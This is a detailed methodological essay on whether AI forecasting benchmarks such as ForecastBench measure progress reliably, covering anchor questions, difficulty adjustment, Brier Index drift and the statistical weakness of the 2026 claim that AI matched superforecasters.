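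Such checks only show how questions changed relative to one another. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) illustrates this with five questions, three of which are equally hard for two groups. If the analyst uses the fifth question, which is harder for one group, as the anchor, it will look equally hard for both by construction, and the three fair questions will seem harder for the other group. Analysts can avoid this error by assuming that most questions have not changed. But if all the anchors became easier by the same amount, comparing them would not reveal it, and the examiners would record the whole change as an improvement in the pupils.

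### The 1986 reading results

Changing how a test presents its anchor questions can also create a false trend. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American children in reading and other subjects. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell steeply for 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly for 13-year-olds.

Officials didn't believe the falls in reading scores. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that test publishers and state officials had seen no similar decline in their own results. The officials looked for an explanation in the statistical procedures, the sampling, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, but found none. The technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors in sampling,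 scaling and quality control. It could not rule out the changes to the assessment itself, and concluded that the size of their effect could not be determined from the existing data.

The Education Department also appointed an outside panel, whose findings are reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Panel members noted that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked pupils more background questions. They also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because a temporary rise in the dropout rate may have removed weaker 17-year-olds from the sample. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, saying she thought the falls in scores were real and that the shift away from phonics might have harmed weak readers among the 9-year-olds. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula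 do not change that fast.

An experiment could do more to settle the argument than further analysis of the old data. In 1988, NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils, a design that testers call a bridge study. If comparable pupils score differently on the two versions, the difference must come from the test.

The main report on this work is Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, says they concluded that reading ability had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The much steeper falls in the original results probably arose because the 1986 test put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) attributes the apparent drop "in part" to changes in the order and context of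 the questions. The researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the results.

Their advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP responded by splitting its programme in two. Kolen describes a main assessment that could follow changes in teaching and a separate trend assessment that kept the same booklets and procedures. The drawback, which Ho calls an apparent paradox in a memo on NAEP, is that a fixed test gradually becomes a worse measure of what pupils are currently learning.

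Evaluators of AI forecasters can make the 1986 mistake by changing the prompt, the search tools or the background information given with a question. A bridge study is easy to run with AI, because the evaluator can test the same systems on the same open questions under the old and new conditions on the same day. A bot can start afresh each time, unlike pupils, who remember the first version when they take the second.

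### A one-hour test of forecasting

Tournaments identify good forecasters slowly. Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, written by a superforecaster from the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 questions, or nine months in that project, to separate consistent skill from a few lucky guesses. Mark Himmelstein, Sophie Ma Zhu and colleagues built a one-hour test for people and report in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. Their top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters.

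Part of the test consists of cognitive tasks, such as continuing a pattern, updating a probability after new evidence, and recognising that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10. The rest consists of real forecasting questions, which still take a month or more to resolve. Telling the Future reports that in an earlier version, the whole test explained over 60% of the variance and the cognitive tasks alone about 40%. That version was also better at identifying the weakest forecasters than the strongest, which makes it less useful for measuring progress among the best.

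The forecasting questions ask for quantities, such as the 12-month percentage change in the US consumer price index for food in May 2024. Tournaments often divide the possible answers to such a question into ranges and ask for the probability of each, as *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* explains. In the Forecasting Proficiency Test, each person instead gives five increasing values, called quantiles. A person's 75% quantile, for example, is the value they think the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below.

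### An IRT model for quantiles

Fabio Setti, Leah Feuerstahler and colleagues fitted an item response model to these answers in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. Since some answers are in dollars and others in percentages, they first put all errors on one scale:

error = (forecast − outcome) / standard deviation of the series in the past.

If a series has varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast of 5 and an outcome of 3 give an error of 1. The model treats each error as a typical error for that quantile of that question plus random variation. The size of this variation depends on skill:

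spread = σ / exp(aθ).

Here σ is the question's difficulty, θ is the person's skill, and a is the question's discrimination. With σ = 0.5 and a = 1, the spread is 0.5 for an average person, 0.18 for someone with θ = 1, and 1.36 for someone with θ = −1. The variation follows Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors.

Each question has a typical error with two parts. One part, b, is the same for all five quantiles and reflects how much the outcome surprised the whole group. The other part gives the normal distance between the quantiles. A person gets the highest θ by giving the five values that the model predicts for the question, so θ depends more on agreement with the group's typical forecast than on closeness to the outcome. If food prices had risen by one more point, everyone's error would have shifted by the same amount, b would have absorbed most of the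 shift, and the estimates of θ would have changed little.

This works for people because the typical forecast of a large group is usually sensible. The researchers planned in advance to use θ from three weeks of the study to predict accuracy in two others, and they report that it predicted well. The approach is riskier for AI. If a new system correctly predicted a jump in food prices that almost everyone else missed, its values would lie far from the typical ones, and the model would lower its θ even though its forecast was better. An ordinary proper score for quantile forecasts, which the researchers also calculated, would reward that forecast.

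### Did the questions stay equally hard?

The data came from 1,194 people who answered 32 questions, divided among six forms. The study had seven waves, one week apart, and five of them included forecasting questions. Wave 7 took place a month before the outcomes. To check whether the question parameters were stable, Setti and colleagues compared estimates from waves 1 and 7, which they describe as a month apart. They plot the comparison and report "reasonable stability", but the accompanying text gives no correlation. They also fixed the discrimination of every question at 1, because stable estimates of it need larger samples, so the comparison provides no evidence that discrimination is stable.

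People found the same questions hard a month later, which is encouraging but not enough to establish a link between years. Both waves concerned the same eventual outcomes, so any surprise in an outcome affected b in both, which partly explains why b was stable. Next year's question about food prices will have a new outcome, perhaps after a more turbulent year, so its b could be different.

A plot or correlation can also look excellent when every question has become easier by the same proportion, and researchers cannot distinguish this from a general rise in skill with a model that sets average skill to 0 in both waves. To separate the two, they would have to hold the parameters of some questions fixed, and they would need a reason to believe that those questions had not become easier.

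### Using a template as an anchor

A new test for AI forecasters could use cognitive tasks instead of real events. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that predict people's forecasting skill without waiting for outcomes. The tasks are repeatable, so they could serve as anchors. But the evidence linking them to forecasting skill comes from studies of people. A language model trained on thousands of similar puzzles could get much better at them without forecasting any better.

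An evaluator can reuse a question template, asking every month whether a given exchange rate or temperature will be higher in 30 days. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the data questions in ForecastBench all take roughly this form, requiring the forecaster to predict a series' value at a future date and compare it with a reference value.

The difficulty of such a question depends on how the series behaves. Suppose its 30-day changes are normally distributed, with a mean of half their standard deviation. The chance of a rise is then 69%, and a forecaster who knows only this has an expected Brier score of 0.213. If the mean rises to 0.6 standard deviations, the chance is 73% and the expected score is 0.199. This 0.014 improvement is nearly a year's progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated for ForecastBench. A slightly steadier economy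 could produce it even if the question's wording and the forecaster's skill stayed the same.

Keeping a fixed mix of question templates reduces drift in difficulty but doesn't eliminate it. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that estimates when a model's financial knowledge runs out, has 200 questions for each of 45 months, always with 70 from research reports, 30 about indicators and 100 from market data. It checked the difficulty of the months with four unchanged versions of Qwen2.5, all released before the months in the comparison. From the first four months to the last four, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 50.2. A drift of 3.9 points hardly affects a conclusion about a 50-point fall, but forecasting benchmarks are used to measure much smaller changes, so even a small drift in difficulty could account for all of the apparent progress.

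Templates also cover only part of forecasting. Bosse and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of finding better information (research difficulty) from the difficulty of making a better prediction from the same information (judgment difficulty). For a question about next month's exchange rate, knowing the series' past volatility may help more than searching for news. If new systems mainly got better at research, a block of such questions would understate their progress on questions about elections or court cases.

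### Too few anchors, and anchors that developers train on

Even templates of constant difficulty give noisy results because each outcome involves luck. Suppose every anchor concerns an event with a 70% chance, and an unchanging system always forecasts 70%. It scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so its score on one question has a standard deviation of 0.18. With 20 independent anchors a year, the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of 0.058, which is more than three years of progress at the ForecastBench rate. The evaluator would need about 1,050 anchors a year to reduce the standard error to 0.008, half of one year's progress. Many series, such as interest rates in neighbouring countries, move together, so the number of anchors needed in practice is higher.

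A larger block does not help if developers prepare for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a forecasting system with statistical tools built for ForecastBench's data questions. The developers chose by hand how much history each tool should use for each source. The language model handled the raw numbers poorly on questions from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics, so they submitted the tool's estimate without using the model. This is sensible engineering and benefits anyone who needs forecasts of those series. Good Judgment has complained more generally that ForecastBench's templates are public.

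An evaluator who uses these questions to link two years can find a false trend. Suppose last year's systems averaged 0.17 on both the anchors and the other questions. This year's systems have a special tool for the anchors and score 0.14 on them, but they still average 0.17 on the other questions, which are new and exactly as hard as last year's. If the evaluator concludes from the anchors that the systems improved by 0.03 everywhere, they must rate the new questions as 0.03 harder to explain the unchanged 0.17. They would then report almost two years' worth of progress on questions on which the systems did not improve.

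Exam boards can keep their anchor questions secret, but a question template reused every month becomes obvious after a few rounds. Checks for memorised questions do not solve this. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's answers to a published question with its answers to a paraphrase. A model that memorised the wording does better on the original. A forecasting system tuned to a particular price series would do equally well on both, as a skilled model would, because its advantage comes from the series, not the wording. Evaluators would learn more by testing it on similar series that its developers had not seen.

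### What AI benchmarks use instead

Formal anchor sets exist elsewhere in AI evaluation. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a reusable set of questions with estimated difficulties that lets evaluators place new questions on the same scale. The set includes only questions on which at least one model in a reference panel has a success rate between 20% and 80%. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) mentions another project that uses anchors to preserve its scale as its tests change.

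No AI forecasting benchmark appears to use a formal anchor block. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes how three live benchmarks find their questions. Polymarket-Sim takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket events that should resolve the next day, and favours those with high trading volume. FutureX collects questions from a variety of websites. ForecastBench combines questions from markets and forecasting platforms with its data questions. The data questions come closest to an anchor block because their forms recur.

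A shared question is probably best used by asking it of an old and a new system on the same day, while it is still open. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for ordinary benchmarks, where every model answers every question and the models link the parts of the test.

Because much of the luck cancels, this comparison needs fewer questions than a link through anchors. If the difference between two similar systems' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, about 160 independent questions give a standard error of 0.008, compared with about 1,050 anchors a year in the earlier example. The evaluator can then compare next year's new system with this year's on a fresh set of questions, and no question has to stay equally hard. But the evaluator has to plan for this, because nobody can put new questions to the old model once its developer withdraws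 it.

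## ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted score

To compare scores across rounds of ForecastBench without repeating questions, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute estimate how hard each question was after it resolves and adjust every forecaster's score by that amount. Bastani and colleagues write that this allows a fair comparison of any two forecasters, even if they answered completely different questions.

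### What a round contains

Half of each round's 500 questions are market questions, taken from the betting and forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other 250 are data questions, which software writes by filling in templates with data from five public sources: ACLED (armed conflict and protest), DBnomics and FRED (mostly economic statistics), Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. One data question from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the preceding 360 days.

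A system gives one probability for a market question and up to eight for a data question, one for each horizon. The institute scores the two question types separately and weights them equally. The superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 resolved data questions, as Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public data and code.

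*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used plain Brier scores at launch. Each round then had 1,000 questions, and every model had to answer all of them. Human forecasters answered 200 of the same questions, so average scores on those 200 were comparable. The averages stopped being comparable when newer models joined in later rounds.

As in the Good Judgment Project, scores vary more between questions than between forecasters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* analyses 12 configurations of forecasting systems, each run five times on 400 ForecastBench questions. The questions account for 62% of the variation in scores and the configurations for 2.7%. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), which compares seven models, the shares are 85% and 0.5%. An error in estimated difficulty that is small compared with the variation between questions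 can therefore be as large as the difference between two systems.

### Difficulty from the market price

The institute computes

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of the pool

and averages it over the questions a forecaster answered. Suppose the average difficulty is 0.15. A Brier score of 0.20 on a question with a difficulty of 0.25 becomes 0.10, while a score of 0.08 on a question with a difficulty of 0.03 becomes 0.20. The pool average is the same for everybody on a given day. It only brings the results back to the usual range of Brier scores.

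For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 90% and a forecaster said 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster's score is 0.04 and the difficulty is 0.01, a difference of 0.03. If it doesn't, the difference is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. When the market's 90% is right, the expected difference is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01, which is the square of the ten-point gap between forecast and price. More generally, for a forecast f, a price m and a true chance q,

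expected difference = (f − q)² − (m − q)².

The term q(1 − q), the perfect forecaster's expected score in the first section, cancels out, so if the forecaster and the market are both perfect, the expected difference is 0 on every question. Much of the luck also cancels out. In the example with the 90% price, the standard deviation of the forecaster's result falls from 0.18 to 0.06.

A market price also makes scores comparable between rounds that share no forecasters, and it stays fixed once the question has resolved. Dominus compared the difficulty files that the institute published on five consecutive days in August 2026. On the main leaderboard, which allows search and other tools, none of the 2,987 market questions changed in difficulty. All of them changed on a second leaderboard for models without tools, where the institute estimates difficulty from the models' own scores. The institute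 told Dominus that the market price is the appropriate reference for systems with tools, and that it plans to retire the second leaderboard.

The reference price is from the day forecasts are due, but the question set gives participants the price from ten days earlier, when the institute compiled the questions. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the older price has a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. A system that relies on the older price therefore starts about 0.008 behind, while one that searches the web can catch up. If last year's systems could not search and this year's can, some of their apparent progress may come from fresher information, which may help users but isn't better judgment.

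### Difficulty from other forecasters' scores

Data questions have no market price, so the institute fits the additive model from the first section (a two-way fixed-effects model) and uses each question's estimated effect as its difficulty.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a way to fit such a model by repeated averaging. First, estimate each question's effect as the average score on it. Then estimate each forecaster's effect as their average distance from those question effects. Then go back and re-estimate the questions, this time allowing for how good the forecasters who answered them were, and repeat until the numbers settle. In this invented example, the questions in both rounds are equally hard:

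| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.20 | – |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| New | – | 0.12 |

The first pass gives round 1 an effect of 0.18 and round 2 an effect of 0.14. The old model is then 0.02 worse than its round's average and the new one 0.02 better, a gap of 0.04. The second pass adjusts for the models in round 1 being weaker on average than those in round 2, which moves the round effects to 0.17 and 0.15 and widens the gap to 0.06. The gap reaches 0.07 after the third pass and eventually 0.08, the correct answer.

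*Evolving with Open Worlds* uses a simpler correction, subtracting the average score on each question, which is the same as stopping after the first pass. One pass gives the final answer there because the paper compares systems on a common set of questions. Across rounds, stopping after one pass would miss half of the progress in this example.

The fixed-effects model finds the full gap only because the middle model is equally good in both rounds. Models without access to news get worse as they age, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses a model to estimate difficulty only for the first 365 days after its release, according to the settings in its *ForecastBench Stability Analysis*. The settings also exclude two dummy forecasters, one that always answers 50% and one that answers at random.

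Because of the age limit, no single model can connect data questions from rounds more than a year apart, so a comparison across two years has to link at least two models. Many models usually run side by side, which averages out some of their individual errors but not errors they share, such as all of them becoming slightly out of date within their first year. If that made every year's questions look 0.005 too hard, a two-year comparison would be off by about 0.01.

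### The 50-day wait

The Forecasting Research Institute begins to resolve a new system's forecasts after 14 days and ranks the system on the leaderboard after 50, according to the institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. GPT-5, for example, first took part in the round of 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October.

The institute chose 50 days by testing how quickly rankings settle. It took models with long records, ranked them on only their first few days or weeks of forecasts, and compared that ranking with the one based on their full records. Dominus reports that the correlation between the two rankings levelled off at around 0.8 to 0.9 for market questions. The early ranking is useful but imperfect, since about 70% of the models in the top quarter after 50 days were also there on their full records.

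After the 50-day wait, a new system's data questions can have resolved only at the 7-day and 30-day horizons, while an older system may also have results at 90 days, 180 days or a year. The adjustment accounts for long-range questions being harder on average. But if new systems are especially good at short-range forecasts, for instance because they search recent news well, they will look better at first than they will a year later.

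### When the adjustment can change a ranking

If every forecaster answers every question, subtracting each question's difficulty from their scores doesn't change their ranking. Each forecaster's average falls by the same amount, the average difficulty of the questions, so the gaps between forecasters stay the same. This is true even if the difficulty estimates are inaccurate.

The forecasting company Vaticinus ranked the models in each of 25 ForecastBench rounds by how far they beat the market price and again by Brier score (Vaticinus Research, 2026, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*). All the models in a round had answered the same market questions, and the two rankings were identical. The adjustment therefore matters only when forecasters answered different questions. This is always the case when comparing separate rounds, so the comparisons that show progress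 depend most on the difficulty estimates.

The choice between the two estimates can matter a lot. Vaticinus Research also looked at 23 superforecasters who each answered between 20 and 56 market questions in July 2024, and calculated both adjustments for them. These are three of the 23:

| Superforecaster | Brier score | Rank by Brier score | Rank by margin over the price | Rank by fixed effects |
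|---|---|---|---|---|
| F04 | 0.050 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| F15 | 0.100 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
| F17 | 0.102 | 17 | 2 | 4 |

F15's questions were harder than F04's: the market's average Brier score was 0.171 on F15's questions and 0.053 on F04's. Both adjustments move F15 up and F04 down, but adjusting by the market price moves them much further. Each person had only 20 or 30 questions, so luck explains some of these shifts. Across all 23 people, the rankings by margin over the price and by Brier score had a correlation of only 0.36.

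Subtracting the price's Brier score before fitting a fixed-effects model gives the same result as fitting the model without the price, because the model's question effects absorb the subtracted score. Evaluators therefore have to choose between the two references. ForecastBench's main leaderboard uses the price for one half of its questions and fixed effects for the other.

### A simulation with known skill

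Nobody knows the true skill of a real forecaster, so the institute tested its method on simulated data, where the correct ranking is known. Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger describe the test in a technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, and Dominus quotes the results. Some scenarios sampled questions on which the market and the forecasters largely agreed about difficulty, and others sampled questions on which they disagreed more than usual.

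The researchers measured success by the Spearman correlation between the estimated and true rankings, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Scoring method | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

Metaculus's peer score measures how far a forecaster's log score exceeds those of other forecasters on the same question, and the Brier skill score measures improvement over a reference forecast. The plain Brier score comes last, as expected when forecasters answer different questions. The peer score probably does worse because, like the per-question average, it doesn't account for how strong the other forecasters are.

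This is good evidence for using the adjusted score to rank forecasters, but it doesn't validate the size of a trend. Suppose three generations of models have true scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08, and a method estimates them as 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14. The rank correlation is 1, but the estimates show only a quarter of the true improvement. A forecast of when AI will reach some level of accuracy depends on the distances between scores, which a rank correlation ignores. To validate those distances, the researchers would need to simulate a field that improves at a known rate while the question pool changes, and check whether the method recovers that rate.

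### The Brier Index

Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the adjusted score on a different scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and wrong scores 0. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index because few people know how to interpret a Brier score of 0.086. That converts to about 71 on the index, the same score as a forecaster who always gives the actual outcome a 71% chance.

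ForecastBench averages the adjusted scores for data and market questions before taking the square root. In April 2026, the superforecasters had an index of 63.9 on data questions and 80.3 on market questions, which correspond to adjusted scores of 0.130 and 0.039. Those scores average 0.085, which gives the published overall index of 70.9. Averaging the two indexes directly would have given 72.1.

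Because of the square root, equal improvements in the Brier score are worth more points near the top of the scale. Going from 0.16 to 0.15 adds 1.3 points, and going from 0.06 to 0.05 adds 2.1. Progress that follows a straight line on one scale therefore curves on the other. When the institute switched scales, its projected date for the best models to match the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, with no new forecasts involved. It said it had no strong evidence that progress was more linear on either scale. (Those projections are now out of date, but the choice of scale affects any projection of this kind.)

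The Forecasting Research Institute also mistakenly wrote at first that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, because a better Brier score always means a better index. A reader objected that for a single question the index is 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points, which does not reward honesty. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58, while someone who forecasts 100% expects 70. The institute thanked the reader for spotting a "technical error" and published a correction.

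The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. Over many independent events with a 70% chance, the honest forecaster's average Brier score approaches 0.21, for an index of about 54, while the average for someone who claims certainty every time approaches 0.30, for an index of about 45. With hundreds of questions, as on ForecastBench, exaggerating does not improve a forecaster's score. The institute says the error does not affect its rankings.

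### A scale that moves

A published index can change while the forecaster's record stays the same, because the pool average in the adjustment formula changes as more questions resolve. This makes the index harder to use for tracking progress.

The superforecasters' market score shows this clearly, because they made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, means that they beat the market slightly. Dominus shows that this figure stayed essentially the same while their published index fell:

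| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Adjusted score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The question pool became 37% harder for the market, which alone lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points. Dominus calculated the pool average from the published index, then confirmed the August figure using the institute's difficulty files.

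If the data half stays as it was in April, the higher pool average also raises the superforecasters' overall adjusted score by 0.010 and lowers their overall index from 70.9 to 69.2. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best models gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025. At that rate, the 1.7-point drop from four months of drift in the scale can hide about eight months of progress.

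Comparing leaderboards from different dates is especially misleading. In April, Good Judgment reported a market index of 75.8 for the leading AI system, which on that day's scale made it very slightly less accurate than the market. A system that scored 75.8 in August would have beaten the market by about 0.018, a larger margin than the superforecasters', but a chart of the two scores would show no progress.

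A chart that takes every model's index from the same night's leaderboard avoids this, because the pool average is then the same for all of them. Readers of any chart of ForecastBench's index, such as the one from the research organisation Epoch AI, should check whether all the points come from one date. Even if they do, the slope depends on which date was used. Suppose an older model scores 0.02 worse than the market and a newer one matches the market. The newer model is 3.9 points ahead on the April scale but 3.4 points ahead on the August scale.

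Analysts who use the benchmark's historical files can also confuse two different scores, because the leaderboard file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, on 4 March 2026 without changing the column names. For market questions, the easiest way to avoid all these problems is to plot the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, without the pool average or the square root. Dominus recommends publishing that number.

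### Do uncertain questions need a smaller correction?

The formula subtracts a question's full difficulty from every forecaster's score. This is correct only if a question that is 0.10 harder for the market is also 0.10 harder for the forecaster. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that forecasters' Brier scores rose by only about 0.067 for each 0.10 rise in the market's. The formula therefore subtracts too much on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

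Suppose two average forecasters are equally good, but the market's average score is 0.05 on the first one's questions and 0.10 on the second's. By this estimate, the second forecaster's raw score is 0.034 worse. The formula subtracts 0.05 more from the second forecaster's score, so after the adjustment the second forecaster looks 0.016 better, which equals a year of progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated in 2025.

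A forecaster who knows little loses little to the market on uncertain questions, so its adjusted score can improve just because more of the questions are uncertain. Suppose a system always answers 50%. If market prices are correct, its Brier score is worse than the market's by an average of (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01 when the price is 60% and (0.5 − 0.95)² = 0.2025 when the price is 95%. If half the questions are priced at 60% and half at 95%, the system is 0.106 worse than the market on average. If the share priced at 95% falls to 40%, it is only 0.087 worse, an apparent improvement of 0.019. Its plain Brier score is 0.25 in both cases, so the false progress comes entirely from the adjustment.

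The figure of 0.67 probably overstates this effect, because it also partly reflects luck. In the earlier example, the forecaster says 80% when the market price is 90%. If the event fails to happen, the market's Brier score is 0.80 higher than if it happens, and the forecaster's is 0.60 higher. The ratio of the forecaster's change to the market's is 0.75, even though the question and its uncertainty are the same. Any forecaster who is more cautious than the market will produce a ratio below one.

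A second test by Dominus avoids the problem by grouping questions by how close the price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster still did best relative to the market on the most uncertain questions, with a difference of 0.035 between the most and least uncertain groups. So the bias is real, whatever the exact ratio, and it could help explain why F15, whose questions were hard for the market, ranks first by margin over the price but sixth by fixed effects.

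The bias is smaller for strong forecasters, who also do well on near-certain questions. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it, the difference between the two groups was only 0.013. Dominus used those 90 entries to estimate how the superforecasters' mix of questions had affected their score. Correcting for this effect barely changed their margin over the market, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A trend line that starts with weak models is more susceptible to the bias, because a change in the mix can shift the early scores much more than the later ones.

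Data questions can also break the additive assumption. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* finds that every method it tested does no better than chance on stock prices but does well on the ACLED conflict questions and the Wikipedia questions, many of which have a nearly certain answer. Suppose a new model improves by 0.10 on conflict questions and not at all on stock questions. Its average gain is 0.05 if the two are equally common, but 0.02 if four-fifths of the questions are about stocks. Subtracting a difficulty for each question cannot remove this 0.03 difference, because the old and new models get the same correction.

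Karger and colleagues limit this problem in ForecastBench by drawing equal numbers of questions from each source and spreading them as evenly as possible over topics, which keeps the mix steadier than a random draw would. But short-range questions resolve first, so the mix of scored questions still differs from the mix asked. An analyst can check how much this matters by recalculating the trend separately for each source and horizon, and for market questions at each price level. If newer models improve within most of these groups, a shift in the mix between groups cannot explain the improvement.

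## The 2026 claim that AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and no recent system answered the same questions, so the claim depends on the difficulty adjustment described in the previous section. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December, so the 2024 forecasts are still the only superforecaster benchmark.

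### How the gap closed

At first, people and models answered the same questions. In the 2024 round, Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when its prompt included the market price and 0.136 when it did not. The median forecasts of 500 members of the public scored 0.121. Easier questions could not explain the superforecasters' lead, and luck was very unlikely to explain it (p < 0.001).

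Later comparisons used adjusted scores, because newer models answered newer questions:

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI entry | Gap | Projected parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, same questions | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 | – |
| October 2025, adjusted | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | November 2026 |
| March 2026, adjusted | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | March 2027 |

For the October 2025 projection, Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of the best models, which were improving by 0.016 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the date of parity ran from December 2025 to January 2028. By March the gap was slightly smaller, but the projected date was four months later. In a survey that the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters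 Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

The gap then closed within four months. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on data questions by May. Dominus dates the first lead on market questions by a system from the company Cassi AI to 29 June, and by August that system led the superforecasters on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index. Cassi's system, the top AI system in July, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

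Parity arrived before the projected date of November 2026, but this does not mean that language models improved faster than the October trend. That trend described models with simple prompts and no access to news. In the same month, the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, who could use any tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January these teams' entries held second and third place, ahead of all the institute's own model configurations. So part of the gain since October came from the search tools and ensembles that the teams built around the models. These additions also help people who need forecasts, but a trend line that starts with plain models and ends with these systems combines progress in the models with progress in the tools around them.

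Early results on the leaderboard can also reverse. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only data questions. Good Judgment pointed out that only one still did by mid-April, after more questions had resolved. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to luck.

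### What a p-value of 0.41 can show

The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The p-values are smaller for the systems that ranked below Cassi's, so the institute was probably testing whether each system was worse than the superforecasters. In that case, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be about a 41% chance of the system falling at least as far behind as it did.

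This does not mean that there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate. A high p-value can come from a small difference or from too little data, and here the data are thin. Dominus resampled the market questions 2,000 times to see how much each side's margin over the market price depends on luck:

| | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
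| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

Each interval implies a standard error of about 0.009. Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.012. Cassi leads by 0.005 on market questions, with a 95% interval from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse.

Market questions make up half of the overall score, so they alone give the overall difference a standard error of about 0.006. If Cassi's system were really 0.01 worse overall, which is more than half a year of progress at the October rate, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the difference about half the time. It would miss it more often counting the errors from data questions too.

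The result is much stronger evidence that the gap has shrunk since 2024. If the data questions are as noisy as the market questions, the overall standard error is about 0.009. A gap of 0.026, as in 2024, would then be about three standard errors and would rarely look like a tie by chance. This reasoning also assumes that the difficulty adjustment is right.

To show parity directly, the institute would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as 0.005, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. The 2024 forecasts cannot provide that precision because only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved by August. Reducing the standard error from 0.009 to 0.003 on the human side alone would take about 470 resolved questions.

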